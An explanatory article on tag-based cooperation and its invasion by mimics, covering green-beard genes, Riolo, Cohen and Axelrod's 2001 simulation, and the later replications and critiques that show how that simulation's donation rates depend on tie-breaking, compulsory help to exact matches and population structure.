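# Tag-based cooperation and its invasion by mimics

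## What is a tag, and when does helping one's like pay?

In tag-based cooperation, agents help others who carry a mark, or tag, similar to their own and refuse those who do not. The agents may be animals, cells, people or software. Because they decide by the tag alone, they do not need to remember earlier meetings, know anyone's reputation or expect to meet again. Biologists have studied versions of the idea since the 1960s and computer scientists since the 1990s, mostly with mathematical models and simulations. Much of their disagreement concerns one weakness, which is that an agent can carry the tag and receive help without giving any.

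A club tie can work as a tag. Suppose a member misses the last train in a strange city, sees a man wearing the club's striped tie, and asks him for a bed for the night. The man agrees, though they have never met and probably never will again. The stripes don't make their wearer generous, and spots would have worked just as well. But as long as most people who wear the tie do favours for others who wear it, the tie is a fair guide to who deserves a favour. That makes it worth having, even for someone who does no favours and simply buys one in a shop.

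A tag, in the general sense, is any observable, initially arbitrary mark that others can use to decide whether to help. *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) lists accents, hats of particular colours, chemical markers and secret handshakes as examples. It addresses cases that the better-known explanations of cooperation do not cover. Kin selection explains help between relatives, direct reciprocity explains help between partners who expect to interact again, and indirect reciprocity explains help that earns the giver a good reputation with third parties. Both kinds of reciprocity require agents to remember or hear about what others did, whereas an agent that relies on tags only has to detect a signal.

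### The donation game

Many models of tags use the donation game, in which two agents meet and only one of them, the donor, has a choice. The donor can give the other, the recipient, a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. Since b exceeds c, a population in which everyone donates does better than one in which nobody does, but in any single meeting the donor does better by not donating. Riolo and colleagues set b at 1 and c at 0.1 and paired agents at random. After each round of meetings, agents with higher scores left more offspring. This step can also represent learning, with agents copying the tag and behaviour of someone who scored better. Under either interpretation, differences in average payoff determine which behaviour spreads.

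A helper is an agent that gives to those who carry its tag. A mimic carries a helper's tag but does not help. Other names for mimics include cheaters, defectors, free riders and, in work on genes, "falsebeards".

Whether helping pays depends on who ends up with the help. Assortment measures this: it is how much likelier a helper is than a non-helper to receive help. If helpers receive help in half of their meetings and non-helpers in a fifth, assortment is 0.3. Helping spreads when assortment times b exceeds c. With b at 1 and c at 0.1, any assortment above 0.1 is enough. (A helper that refuses some of its partners does not pay c every time, so the exact comparison uses its average cost per meeting, which is a little easier to beat.)

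Population structure also affects whether helping is beneficial. In a well-mixed population, every agent is equally likely to meet every other. In a structured (or "viscous") population, agents meet their neighbours and offspring settle near their parents. A helper there has many relatives close by, most of them also helpers, so some assortment arises even without tags. In a well-mixed population, any assortment has to come from the tag, which makes the tag's effect easier to isolate.

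### Forty reds and sixty blues

In an example well-mixed population of 100 agents, 40 are red and help anyone red, while 60 are blue and help nobody. Each donation gives the recipient b = 1 and takes c = 0.1 from the donor. Each agent has one chance to donate and, on average, one chance to receive.

A red helper meets another red in 40% of its turns as donor and loses 0.1 each time, an average loss of 0.04. As a recipient, it meets a red donor 40% of the time and gains 1, an average gain of 0.40, so its net payoff is 0.36. The blues neither gain nor lose anything. (These figures are approximate, because only 39 of the 99 agents a helper can meet are fellow helpers.) Assortment is 0.40, four times the minimum under the rule, so the helpers spread.

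If 20 of the blues turn red without changing their behaviour, the helpers cannot tell them from other helpers. The helpers therefore donate in 60% of their turns instead of 40%, which raises their average cost to 0.06. They still receive help from the same 40 agents, so their payoff falls to 0.34. The 20 mimics receive as much help as the helpers do but give none, so they score 0.40. The remaining blues still score zero.

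If all 60 blues turn red, the helpers donate every time. They earn 0.30 and the mimics 0.40.

| Population | Helpers' payoff | Mimics' payoff | Blues' payoff | Assortment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 red helpers, 60 blues | 0.36 | none present | 0 | 0.40 |
| 40 red helpers, 20 red mimics, 40 blues | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 40 red helpers, 60 red mimics | 0.30 | 0.40 | none present | 0 |

In the last row the tag has no effect. In a population without tags, forty agents who gave to everybody would also earn 0.30, and the non-helpers would also earn 0.40. The tag protects helpers from outsiders, but not from non-helpers who carry the same tag.

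In the middle row, assortment is still 0.27, well above the threshold, and helpers do much better than the average non-helper, who scores 0.13. Helping is therefore still spreading, and the number of helpers alone would not reveal a problem. But the non-helpers are two very different groups. The mimics score higher than everyone else and grow fastest while the blues shrink, so the average non-helper becomes more like a mimic. If the number of helpers stays at 40, they start to do worse than the average non-helper when the 47th of the 60 blues turns red.

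The donation rate, the share of meetings that end in a gift, is not a warning sign either, because mimics at first raise it by giving the helpers more people to help. It is 16% in the first population, 24% in the second and 40% in the third. It falls only later, as the helpers die out. By the time 10 helpers remain among 90 mimics, each helper receives 0.10, only just enough to make up for what it loses by giving, and each mimic also receives only 0.10.

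Mimics do better than helpers throughout this decline. Both receive the same help, but a mimic saves c in every meeting with a red agent, so its advantage equals c times the share of reds in the population. This advantage is 0.06 in the second population and 0.10 in the third, and it stays above zero as long as any reds remain. Without some other mechanism, a tag in a well-mixed population benefits helpers only until the first mimics arrive and multiply.

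### Two origins of mimics

In the example, the mimics were outsiders who acquired the tag, like the man who buys the club tie in a shop. Mimics can also come from inside the group. A member may stop doing favours but keep wearing the tie, and in a population that reproduces, some descendants of red helpers may inherit the colour but not the helping.

The two kinds of mimic behave identically, but insiders who stop helping harm the remaining helpers much more than outsiders who adopt the tag. If 20 of the 40 red helpers in the earlier example stop helping, the other 20 can receive help only from one another, and each earns 0.16. Each helper earned 0.34 when the 20 mimics came from among the 60 blues. An outsider who turns red lowers each helper's payoff by 0.001, because helpers now have one more individual to help, while an insider who stops helping lowers each remaining helper's payoff by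 0.01, because they have lost a source of help. The second loss is b/c times the first, which here is ten times.

The first blue to turn red raises its payoff from nothing to about 0.40, whereas the first helper to stop helping gains only 0.04, going from 0.36 to about 0.40. On these numbers, an outsider gains ten times as much from mimicry as an insider does, even though an insider's mimicry does ten times as much damage to each helper.

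The two kinds of mimic also call for different remedies. A tag that is hard to counterfeit keeps out outsiders who would copy it, but it doesn't stop a member who already has the tag from ceasing to help. Linking helping to the tag, so that a lineage can't lose one without the other, prevents that lapse, but an outsider may still acquire the same appearance by another route. Evidence that a population resists one kind of mimic is therefore poor evidence that it resists the other, and simulations that include only one kind can make tags look safer than they are.

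### From green beards to tags

The idea began as a thought experiment about genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton was working out how natural selection could favour altruism, behaviour that lowers the fitness of the individual that performs it. He found that a trait spreads when rB > C, where B is the benefit to the recipient, r is the relatedness between the two parties, and C is the cost to the actor. This is now known as Hamilton's rule. Relatedness usually comes from family, but Hamilton showed that it need not by imagining a gene, or a tight cluster of genes, that gives its carrier a conspicuous mark, makes the carrier distinguish those who have the mark from those who do not, and makes it help those who have the mark at a cost to itself. *Greenbeards* (Gardner and West, 2009) explains that such a gene can spread even among individuals who share no other genes, because the relatedness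 that matters is similarity at the place in the genome that governs the helping.

Richard Dawkins named the idea in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) after his example, in which individuals with green beards were kind to others with green beards. In *The greenbeard effect*, Gardner doubts that Hamilton meant the idea as a prediction about real organisms.

Green beards obey Hamilton's rule, though this was unclear for some time. The biologist David Queller argued in 1984 that they did not, because the average relatedness between partners in a well-mixed population is zero, so the rule would forbid altruism that green beards plainly allow. Gardner and West reply that the average should be taken over the partners who actually receive help. Relatedness is a statistical measure of how genetically similar two individuals are compared with the population average. Everyone who receives a green beard's help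 carries the green-beard gene, so their relatedness to the giver at that gene is 1. If p is the share of green beards in the population, the gene's net advantage is p(b − c), which is positive at any frequency as long as b exceeds c. With p = 0.4 and the values of b and c used above, the advantage is 0.36, which equals the red helpers' payoff before the mimics came.

Relatedness falls as mimics spread. When 20 blues have turned red, two in three of the agents that receive help are helpers, compared with 40% of the whole population. Relatedness is the first share minus the second, divided by the largest difference possible, which gives (2/3 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.44. When everyone is red, recipients are no more likely to be helpers than anyone else, so relatedness is zero. Helping then doesn't pay under Hamilton's rule, which agrees with the payoffs.

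Gardner and West trace the worry about impostors to Dawkins's 1976 book, to John Maynard Smith in the same year and to Alan Grafen in 1984. They also state the problem precisely. If everyone in a population has the green-beard gene, and a second gene arises that suppresses the helping but leaves the beard, selection favours this falsebeard at every frequency. Recombination, the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, can also produce falsebeards by combining the beard of one parent with the unhelpful behaviour of the other. For that reason, Gardner expects green beards to be more common in organisms that reproduce asexually.

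Biologists also doubted green beards because a single gene seemed unlikely to produce a mark, the ability to recognise it and a suitable response. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins wrote that green beards would not exist in nature. This second doubt has held up less well than the first. In *Gestational drive and the green-bearded placenta*, Haig (1996) pointed out that the sceptics had pictured sophisticated perception and complicated behaviour, when a molecule on a cell's surface that sticks to copies of itself can serve as both the mark and the means of recognising it. Biologists have since described several green-beard genes, mostly in microbes.

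Dawkins also distinguished the green beard from what he called the armpit effect, in which an animal favours neighbours that smell as it does. Individuals respond to a shared mark in both cases, but a shared smell usually indicates a shared family, and relatives resemble one another across the whole genome, including whichever genes govern helping. A green beard indicates only that its bearer has the beard gene and the genes inherited closely with it. Most social tags, including the club tie, are more like the green beard in this respect.

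The word "tag" came from computing. John Holland, a pioneer of programs that learn by imitating evolution, had used tags in such programs as something like addresses, to determine which rules responded to which messages. In a 1993 working paper for the Santa Fe Institute, he applied the idea to social interaction. If agents prefer partners with certain tags, and tags and behaviour both evolve, then a tag that meant nothing at first can come to predict how its bearer behaves. His agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if neither does, and tags helped players who reciprocated cooperation find one another. Because partners met repeatedly, tags could aid reciprocity without having to replace it. In 2001 Riolo and colleagues removed the repetition, so that agents met only strangers and had only a tag and a rule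 for judging similarity, and still found helping in roughly three meetings out of four.

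## What did Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod's simulation find?

The simulation is a very simple program in which agents helped in three out of four meetings. Each agent consists of two numbers and can only compare tags, donate or refuse, and reproduce. Riolo and colleagues found that most of the population soon has nearly the same tag, and that agents with this tag help one another. From time to time, a less generous newcomer exploits the group. Its descendants then replace the group and also help one another.

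### The algorithm

The population has 100 agents. Each has a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance, the largest difference between its own tag and another agent's at which it still donates. For example, an agent with a tag of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.03 donates to anyone whose tag is from 0.47 to 0.53. Tolerance cannot fall below zero, and an agent with zero tolerance donates only to agents with tags identical to its own. At the start, the program draws all tags and tolerances at random from between 0 and 1.

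Each generation begins with the meetings. Every agent gets P chances to donate, each time to a random member of the population. With P = 3, an agent has three chances to give and, on average, three chances to receive. Agent A donates to agent B if

|tag of A − tag of B| ≤ tolerance of A.

Only the donor's tolerance counts, so a tolerant agent may help an intolerant one that would not help it back. As before, a donation lowers the donor's payoff by c = 0.1 and raises the recipient's by b = 1. Agents never misread a tag, an assumption that some later models relax. In *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (2026), for instance, the condition for cooperation depends partly on how sharply agents can tell similar partners from dissimilar ones.

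To produce the next generation, the program compares each agent's total score with that of another agent chosen at random and gives an offspring to whichever scored higher. On average, the best scorer has two offspring, the median scorer one and the worst scorer none. The size of the difference between two scores doesn't affect which agent gets the offspring.

Finally, each offspring inherits its parent's tag and tolerance, subject to mutation. With probability 0.1, it gets a new random tag between 0 and 1. Its tolerance also has a 0.1 probability of changing, by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. If the new tolerance is negative, the program sets it to zero.

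Riolo and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times for each combination of settings, with each run lasting 30,000 generations. They also tried starting every agent with a tolerance of 0.5 or 0.005, and the results hardly differed after the early generations.

### How often agents donated

With three pairings and a cost of 0.1, agents donated in 73.6% of meetings. The rate is about 67% at the start, but only because tags and tolerances are drawn at random. Two random tags differ by a third on average, and a random tolerance exceeds the difference between them two times in three. Selection soon removes the very tolerant agents, and average tolerance settles at about 0.02. If tags were still evenly spread, agents with so little tolerance would donate in only about 4% of meetings. They donate far more often because most of them have the same tag.

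The donation rate could not have gone much above 80%. In every generation a tenth of the agents have new random tags, so at most about 90% can share one tag, and the donor and recipient both belong to that majority in at most 81% of meetings. In *A minimal model for tag-based cooperation* (2003), Traulsen and Schuster ran the simulation without tag mutations. One tag spread to everyone, and the donation rate rose to 100%.

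Riolo and colleagues also varied the number of pairings and the score an agent gives up by donating. In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) reimplemented the program twice and matched the main result but not some of the others. They traced the discrepancy to how ties are broken when two agents compare scores, which the 2001 description does not specify. The new program reproduces the original figures almost exactly if the agent whose turn it is wins every tie, but some of the figures change a great deal if ties are broken at random.

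| Pairings (P) | Cost (c) | Riolo and colleagues | Edmonds and Hales, current agent wins ties | Edmonds and Hales, coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 4.3% | 4.4% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 73.5% | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 60.1% | 60.5% | 61.0% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 24.7% | 26.2% | 45.9% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

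In the original results, the donation rate jumps from 4.3% with two pairings to 73.6% with three. Riolo and colleagues explained that more pairings give an agent a better chance of meeting another that will help it, so similar tags spread more easily. But much of the jump depends on the tie rule, since breaking ties with a coin toss raises the donation rate with two pairings to 42.6%.

This is probably because many agents score exactly zero when they meet few others. Nothing changes among these agents if they keep their own tags after a tie, but if a coin toss decides, many of them copy someone else. Two agents can then end up with the same tag by chance, which is enough to start a group of helpers. Edmonds and Hales also ran an extreme case in which every agent had zero tolerance. With three pairings, the donation rate was 75.3% when a coin toss decided ties. It was 0.0% when the current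 agent won ties, because agents with different tags all scored zero and none copied another.

The original donation rate stays between 73.5% and 73.7% for every cost from 0.05 to 0.3, then falls to 60.1% at 0.4, 24.7% at 0.5 and 2.2% at 0.6. It barely changes at first because reproduction depends only on how the agents' scores rank, and every cost below a third produces the same ranking. With three pairings, an agent can donate at most three times in a generation. If the cost is below a third, three donations cost less than a single gift brings in, so an agent that receives more gifts always outscores one that receives fewer. Between agents that receive the same number, the one that gave less scores higher.

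When a donor gives up more than a third of what the recipient gains, an agent that donates often can lose to one that received less. At exactly half, two donations cancel out one gift received, which creates many extra ties, so the tie rule again makes a large difference.

Riolo and colleagues also tried a copying rule in which an agent adopts a better scorer's tag and tolerance with a probability proportional to the gap between their scores. With one pairing, this rule produced a donation rate of 49%, compared with 2% under the usual rule. The thresholds for pairings and cost thus depend heavily on details of the program. The rate of about 74% at three pairings and low cost is much more robust, because the original program and both new versions produced rates within half a percentage point of each other.

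### The rise and fall of clusters

At first, agents with low tolerance do best, because they receive help from tolerant agents but donate less often themselves. In a typical run, average tolerance fell from about 0.5 to 0.020 in the first 70 generations, and the donation rate fell from 67% to 43%. By chance, however, small groups of agents with low tolerance had similar tags. These groups prospered because their members helped one another, and the more members a group had, the more help each received. Before long, 75–80% of the population had tags within one another's tolerance, forming what Riolo and colleagues call a dominant cluster.

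Most members of a dominant cluster share an arbitrary tag that they inherited from the same ancestor. When a cluster first becomes dominant, 79% of its members on average have exactly the same tag, and ten generations later 97% do. The members that disappear in between gave to the majority and got nothing back, because their tolerance was wide enough to include the common tag but the majority's was too narrow to include theirs. Edmonds and Hales likewise found that almost no donations went to agents with a different tag. Riolo and colleagues accept that common descent strongly influenced the cooperation they observed.

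Once a cluster dominates, its members' tolerance has little effect on their scores. Members with tolerances of 0.005 and 0.03 both help everyone who has the cluster's tag, and there are hardly any other agents nearby whom only the more tolerant one would help. Because there is so little selection against higher tolerance, the average drifts upward, from 0.010 when a cluster becomes dominant to 0.027 when its dominance ends.

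This makes the cluster easier to exploit. Suppose its members have a tag of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.027, and a new agent appears with a tag of 0.52 and a tolerance of 0.005. The tags differ by 0.02, so every member helps the newcomer, but the newcomer helps none of them and is in effect a mimic for the cluster. However, its offspring inherit its tag and help one another.

The newcomers' advantage grows as they multiply. If the old cluster makes up a share o of the population and the new one a share n, old members receive help only from other old members, while new members receive it from both clusters. Old members also pay for donations to both, while new members pay only for donations to their own. In an average meeting, a new member therefore does better than an old one by

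bn + co.

At the beginning, when n is close to zero and o is 0.8, the advantage is 0.08, all of it from costs that the newcomer avoids. By the time each cluster has 40% of the population, the advantage is 0.44, and 0.40 of that comes from help that the old members no longer receive. The donation rate drops during the takeover because new members refuse to donate to old ones. If we ignore the fifth of the population outside both clusters, the rate falls from 64% to 48% in this example, then returns to 64% when the old cluster has died out. In the typical run, such takeovers happened at generations 226 and 356.

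Higher tolerance also lets more agents with new tags get help from the cluster. About ten agents per generation get a new tag. One of these tags falls within the cluster members' range about every five generations when their tolerance is 0.010, and about every two generations when it is 0.027. Most such agents never start a new cluster. Many inherit the cluster's tolerance and so help its members in return, and others die out by chance before they have many offspring.

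The red mimics in the earlier example also outscored the helpers, but they did not help one another, so helping died out as they spread. In the 2001 program, an agent cannot refuse to help another with an identical tag, so each takeover ends with a new group of helpers.

### Two tags and two tolerances

Traulsen and Schuster simplified the model so that they could analyse it mathematically. Their version has only two tags, red and blue, and two levels of tolerance. Tolerant agents help everyone, and intolerant agents help only their own colour. Both agents in a meeting can now give help as well as receive it. The table shows what the agent on the left earns from meeting the agent at the top.

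| | Tolerant red | Tolerant blue | Intolerant red | Intolerant blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant red | b − c | b − c | b − c | −c |
| Tolerant blue | b − c | b − c | −c | b − c |
| Intolerant red | b − c | b | b − c | 0 |
| Intolerant blue | b | b − c | 0 | b − c |

When a tolerant agent meets an intolerant agent of another colour, the tolerant agent helps and loses c, while the intolerant agent gains b without helping. Two intolerant agents of different colours don't help each other. In all other pairs, both agents help and each gains b − c.

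An intolerant agent never does worse than a tolerant one of the same colour. Both receive the same help, but the intolerant agent saves c whenever it meets an agent of the other colour. Its advantage is therefore c times the other colour's share of the population, which is zero when only one colour is left.

Traulsen and Schuster used an equation to track the shares of the four types instead of simulating individual agents. In each generation, a type's share grows if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less. The equation includes no randomness and, at this stage, no mutations.

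Almost every starting population ends up with a single colour. The possible starting points form two basins of attraction, which are regions that lead to the same outcome: from one basin only reds survive, and from the other only blues. A flat plane separates them. With b = 1, Traulsen and Schuster's formula for the plane amounts to a simple rule. Reds win if

(intolerant reds − intolerant blues) > c × (tolerant reds − tolerant blues).

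The intolerant agents largely decide which colour wins, since only they favour their own colour. Adding tolerant reds makes a red victory slightly less likely. They help blues as readily as reds, and the more reds there are, the more an intolerant blue gains by refusing to help them.

The majority color can therefore lose. Suppose c is 0.1 and the population is 40% tolerant reds, 20% tolerant blues, 20.5% intolerant reds and 19.5% intolerant blues. Reds make up 60.5% of the population, but they lead among intolerant agents by only one percentage point, and the rule requires more than two. Intolerant blues earn about 0.756 per meeting and intolerant reds about 0.745, and the blues eventually take over.

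Once all agents are the same colour, tolerant and intolerant agents both earn b − c in every meeting, so neither type gains on the other. The population stays at whatever mixture of the two types it had when the other colour disappeared.

A few new blues usually cannot spread among the reds. If a share x of the reds is intolerant, a lone intolerant blue receives help only from the tolerant reds and earns b(1 − x), while the reds earn b − c. The blue does better only if x is below c/b. With b at 1 and c at 0.1, more than 90% of the reds would have to be tolerant. Normally most are intolerant, because tolerant reds did worse while there were still blues to exploit them. Traulsen and Claussen (2004) similarly conclude in *Similarity based cooperation and spatial segregation* that one group dies out in a well-mixed population, and that the two can alternate in dominance only if something makes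 agents more tolerant.

### What pushes tolerance upward

Traulsen and Schuster next added a bias towards tolerance. In every generation, a small fraction of the intolerant agents became tolerant but kept their colour. In an all-red population, nothing counteracts this. If the fraction is 1%, a population that starts almost entirely intolerant takes about 230 generations to become 90% tolerant. From then on, any remaining intolerant blues do better than the reds. They spread and drive out the reds, then gradually become tolerant themselves, and intolerant reds can return. As long as the fraction is small, doubling it doubles the frequency of these takeovers.

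The 2001 program contains no explicit rule of this kind. Its upward bias in tolerance comes from the rule that sets negative tolerances to zero. Random changes to tolerance are as likely to be negative as positive, but an agent with zero tolerance cannot go lower. When Traulsen and Schuster repeated the original simulation, 50.0% of tolerance mutations raised tolerance and 39.8% lowered it. The remaining tenth were negative changes to agents already at zero, so they had no effect.

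Riolo and colleagues had already suggested that mutations near zero caused the drift. Traulsen and Schuster measured the drift and showed that their simpler model has no takeovers without it. They also ran the original simulation without tolerance mutations. Within 100 generations every agent had the same low tolerance, and most of the population still belonged to a dominant cluster, whose average tag changed only slowly.

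Real populations could experience a similar push for other reasons, so the cycle may be more than a side effect of how the program handles negative numbers. Riolo and colleagues compare the push to animals losing their ability to tell others apart when they gain little from keeping it. Traulsen and Claussen suggest that discriminating may itself lower an agent's fitness, in which case an agent surrounded by its own kind would do better without it. Either explanation makes a cycle plausible, but neither determines its speed. In the simulation, the timing depends on mutation settings that Riolo and colleagues did not base on any particular species or society.

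The two-colour model is less informative about cost. With a push of 1%, the colours alternate in dominance for costs between about 0.02 and 0.66. Above that, one colour stays dominant. When intolerant blues start to spread among tolerant reds, they also give intolerant reds an advantage over tolerant ones. At high costs, this advantage is large enough for the reds to become intolerant again and repel the invasion. Above about 0.73, even these swings in tolerance stop. A high cost thus protects an established cluster in this model, whereas in the original simulation donations almost disappear at a cost of 0.6.

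The models differ because two colours make it easy to find a match. Even if nobody is tolerant and the colours are equally common, half of all meetings are between agents of the same colour, so the donation rate cannot fall below 50%. In the original, tags can take any value between 0 and 1, and agents must build up a group with the same tag before they can help one another regularly. Szabó and Fáth write in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that the four types reproduce the main features of the 2001 model. This is true of how clusters replace one another, but the simpler model cannot explain how clusters form or why high costs prevent them.

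Cooperation also does not require the cycle of tolerance. When Edmonds and Hales kept every agent's tolerance at zero and broke ties with a coin toss, the donation rate was 75.3%, slightly higher than the 73.7% they found when tolerance could evolve. Donations between agents with identical tags were enough to sustain cooperation, and tolerance mainly gave newcomers a way to exploit it.

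## Was the cooperation built into the model?

Agents in the 2001 program had to help any agent with exactly their own tag, though they could refuse others. Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, argued that this rule was responsible for the cooperation. When they let agents refuse everyone, the donation rate fell from 73.6% to 1.48%. Riolo and colleagues accepted this result but disagreed that the rule explained the cooperation, and later researchers tested both sides' assumptions.

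### The floor at zero

Agents had to help any agent with an identical tag, because identical tags differ by zero and tolerance could not fall below zero. Nearly all members of an established cluster had the same tag, so this rule covered most of their meetings. An agent could exploit others by refusing to help those with nearby tags, but it had to help its own descendants as long as they kept its tag.

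Roberts and Sherratt lowered the minimum tolerance from zero to minus one millionth and changed nothing else. An agent with this minimum tolerance gives to nobody, not even an agent with an identical tag, because a tag difference of zero is still greater than its tolerance. They chose a value so close to zero so that practically any upward mutation would turn the agent back into a helper. Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, the donation rate averaged 1.48%, with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points.

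An agent that has the cluster's tag but refuses to help anyone keeps the points it would have lost by helping, like the red mimics in the earlier example. Because reproduction depends only on the ranking of scores, even a small saving is enough to give it an advantage. In a cluster that makes up 80% of the population, with three pairings per generation, two members receive the same number of gifts about one time in five. If one of them is a mimic, it nearly always has the higher score. Its offspring inherit both the tag and the refusal to help, so a takeover by mimics leaves a group that gives nothing instead of a new group of helpers.

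Mimics inherit their tag from an ancestor they share with the donors, so they don't need to counterfeit it. Roberts and Sherratt pointed out that agents with the same tag in the original program also shared the rule of donating to each other, so a form of kin selection could support cooperation. In their version, two agents could share the tag without sharing the rule. Tags are random numbers that practically never coincide by chance, so identical tags still indicate a common ancestor. But that ancestor may have lived many generations ago, and one offspring in ten has a mutated tolerance, so a matching tag is poor evidence that its bearer will help.

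Traulsen and Schuster give an algebraic version of the objection. If agents that never donate replace the intolerant agents in their two-colour model, the payoffs become those of the prisoner's dilemma. Regardless of colour, a non-donor earns b from a donor and nothing from another non-donor, while a donor earns b − c with another donor and loses c with a non-donor. This change is more drastic than Roberts and Sherratt's because the remaining donors help both colours, so no agent in the model responds to tags any more.

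### The authors' reply

Riolo and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature*. They agreed that agents in their model always donated to an exact match, and they had repeated the new experiment and obtained the same result. They also agreed that mimics can invade any particular group of helpers. But they disputed that this settles how much helping there will be in a population with many tags, where new groups keep forming as old ones die out.

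Suppose a group of helpers keeps the donation rate at 80% for 90 generations before mimics destroy it, and a new group takes 10 generations to form, during which nobody donates. The average donation rate is then 72%. If groups instead last 10 generations and take 90 to replace, the average is 8%. Mimics destroy every group in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from how long groups last and how long their replacements take to form.

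This distinction is sound, but it isn't enough to defend the original result. Roberts and Sherratt's 1.48% was also an average over 30,000 generations, which gave new groups ample time to form. The reply therefore also depends on the claim that the critics' version produced mimics unusually often. Riolo and colleagues wrote that similarity can support cooperation if mutations are less strongly biased towards never donating.

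Traulsen and Schuster found that a tenth of tolerance mutations had no effect, which gives some idea of that bias. A mutation has no effect only if it is negative and the agent is already at the floor. Half of all mutations are negative, so about a fifth of the agents must have had a tolerance of exactly zero. Roberts and Sherratt lowered the floor by a millionth, so that agents at the floor helped nobody, and this changed the behaviour at one of the most common values of tolerance.

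Agents further from the floor also produce mimics. The average tolerance when a cluster first becomes dominant is 0.010. At that tolerance, about 1.6% of an agent's offspring would refuse everyone, so a cluster of 80 agents would produce more than one new mimic per generation. In the original program, a potential exploiter appeared only about once in five generations at the same tolerance.

Mutation also turns about 5% of a mimic's offspring back into helpers, compared with the 1.6% of helpers' offspring that become mimics. But most of these new helpers have the same tag as the mimics around them, so they give to agents that give nothing back. To start a protected group, a helper also needs a new tag. Both changes happen together in about one birth in 200, or once every two generations in a population of 100. Even then, the new helper has nobody to exchange help with until it has offspring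 that keep its tag. The critics' program therefore makes it hard for a group of helpers to form and stay intact, though not for an individual to become a helper.

Riolo and colleagues had tested the point with a more general model, with their original program at one extreme and Roberts and Sherratt's at the other. They reported that cooperation could evolve between these extremes. The amount of cooperation depended on how often agents that never donate appeared, the number of pairings, the cost of donating and the way agents reproduced or learned. They also gave agents a separate trait that determined whether they never donated or followed the usual rule, and again found cooperation. But the reply contains no donation rates for these experiments, only an offer of details on request, so readers can't tell how far the settings had to move from Roberts and Sherratt's version before cooperation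 returned, or how much returned.

Their last argument was that cooperation could not have been built into the program, because the program often produced very little of it. Agents had to donate to exact matches at every setting, yet they rarely donated with one pairing or at a cost of 0.6, however the program broke ties. The compulsory rule is therefore not enough to produce cooperation, though Roberts and Sherratt had shown that cooperation at the original settings collapses without it. "Built in" is too strong a description of a rule that is necessary but not sufficient.

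### Strict comparisons and inexact copies

Edmonds and Hales found that a much smaller change to the code has the same effect. They replaced "less than or equal to" with "less than", so that an agent donated only if the difference between the tags was smaller than its tolerance. The donation rate was 0.0% for every number of pairings from one to ten and every cost from 0.05 to 0.6, and average tolerance fell to 0.000.

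This is close to Roberts and Sherratt's experiment in another form. No difference can be smaller than zero, so an agent with zero tolerance now refuses to help even an exact match. The minimum tolerance is still zero, but agents at that minimum become mimics. The description "agents help those who are sufficiently similar" fits either version of the comparison, so a reader who had only that description could not have known that the main result depended on the choice.

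The experiment with tolerance fixed at zero showed that agents who helped only exact matches could sustain a donation rate of 75.3% when a coin toss decided ties. Under the original tie rule, the rate was zero with up to six pairings and only 7.6% with ten. Tolerance seems to have helped groups get started under that rule, because early gifts between agents with different tags gave some agents higher scores than others, and the higher scorers' tags could then spread.

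Edmonds and Hales then made tag copying slightly inexact by adding a very small random amount to each tag whenever an agent reproduced. They kept the 10% chance of an entirely new tag. With three pairings, the donation rate fell from 73.7% to 4.0% with a coin toss, and to 1.5% under the original tie rule. If agents had been cooperating because they were similar, the change should have made little difference, since offspring still closely resembled their parents.

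Inexact copying mattered because relatives were no longer exact matches, so agents needed some tolerance to help them. An agent with less tolerance than its relatives could receive their help and refuse to return it. Selection therefore favoured ever lower tolerance, and the average fell to 0.005, compared with 0.018 when copying was exact. Roberts and Sherratt had given agents the option of refusing an exact match. Inexact copying had a similar effect without changing the minimum tolerance, because few agents still matched exactly.

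More pairings restored only a little of the cooperation. With a coin toss, the donation rate rose to 15.5% at eight pairings and then fell to 12.1% at ten. Edmonds and Hales found still lower rates with 20 and 40 pairings and did not explain the decline.

They concluded that the 2001 simulation supports a narrower claim than its authors made. Compulsory donation to agents with identical inherited tags can establish cooperation without reciprocity, provided that groups of agents with the same tag can copy themselves exactly. They called this "a somewhat less significant result". The tie rule is very important with two pairings but has little to do with this conclusion, because inexact copying ruins cooperation at three pairings under every tie rule they tried.

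Exact copying is the easier of the two conditions to satisfy outside a computer. A gene variant usually passes unchanged from parent to offspring, and a club can issue the same tie to everyone, although an accent varies from speaker to speaker. Compulsion is harder to satisfy, because something would have to prevent those who have the tag from keeping it while withholding their help. If Riolo and colleagues' unpublished experiments were right, compulsion was not strictly necessary.

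### A ring of neighbours

In *Genetic Stability and Territorial Structure Facilitate the Evolution of Tag-Mediated Altruism* (2006), Spector and Klein found cooperation even when agents could refuse anyone. They kept Roberts and Sherratt's lower floor, which allowed such refusals, but arranged the population of 100 in a ring. Agents could donate only to others within a certain distance along the ring, and compared scores only with those same agents. In the most restricted case, each agent had two possible partners, one on either side.

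This change alone raised the donation rate from 1.48% to 55.8%. When Spector and Klein also lowered the mutation rate from 0.1 to 0.01, the donation rate rose to 84.1%, higher than in the original program.

The ring limits how many helpers a mimic can exploit. An agent that outscores its neighbour replaces it with a copy of itself, so a successful mimic soon has mimics next to it and receives nothing from them. Helpers likewise end up next to their own relatives, most of whom also help. Mimics get help only at the border between the two groups. A lower mutation rate keeps neighbours alike for longer, in both their tags and their willingness to donate. As with two-dimensional models of neighbours, some of this benefit would exist even if agents had no tags.

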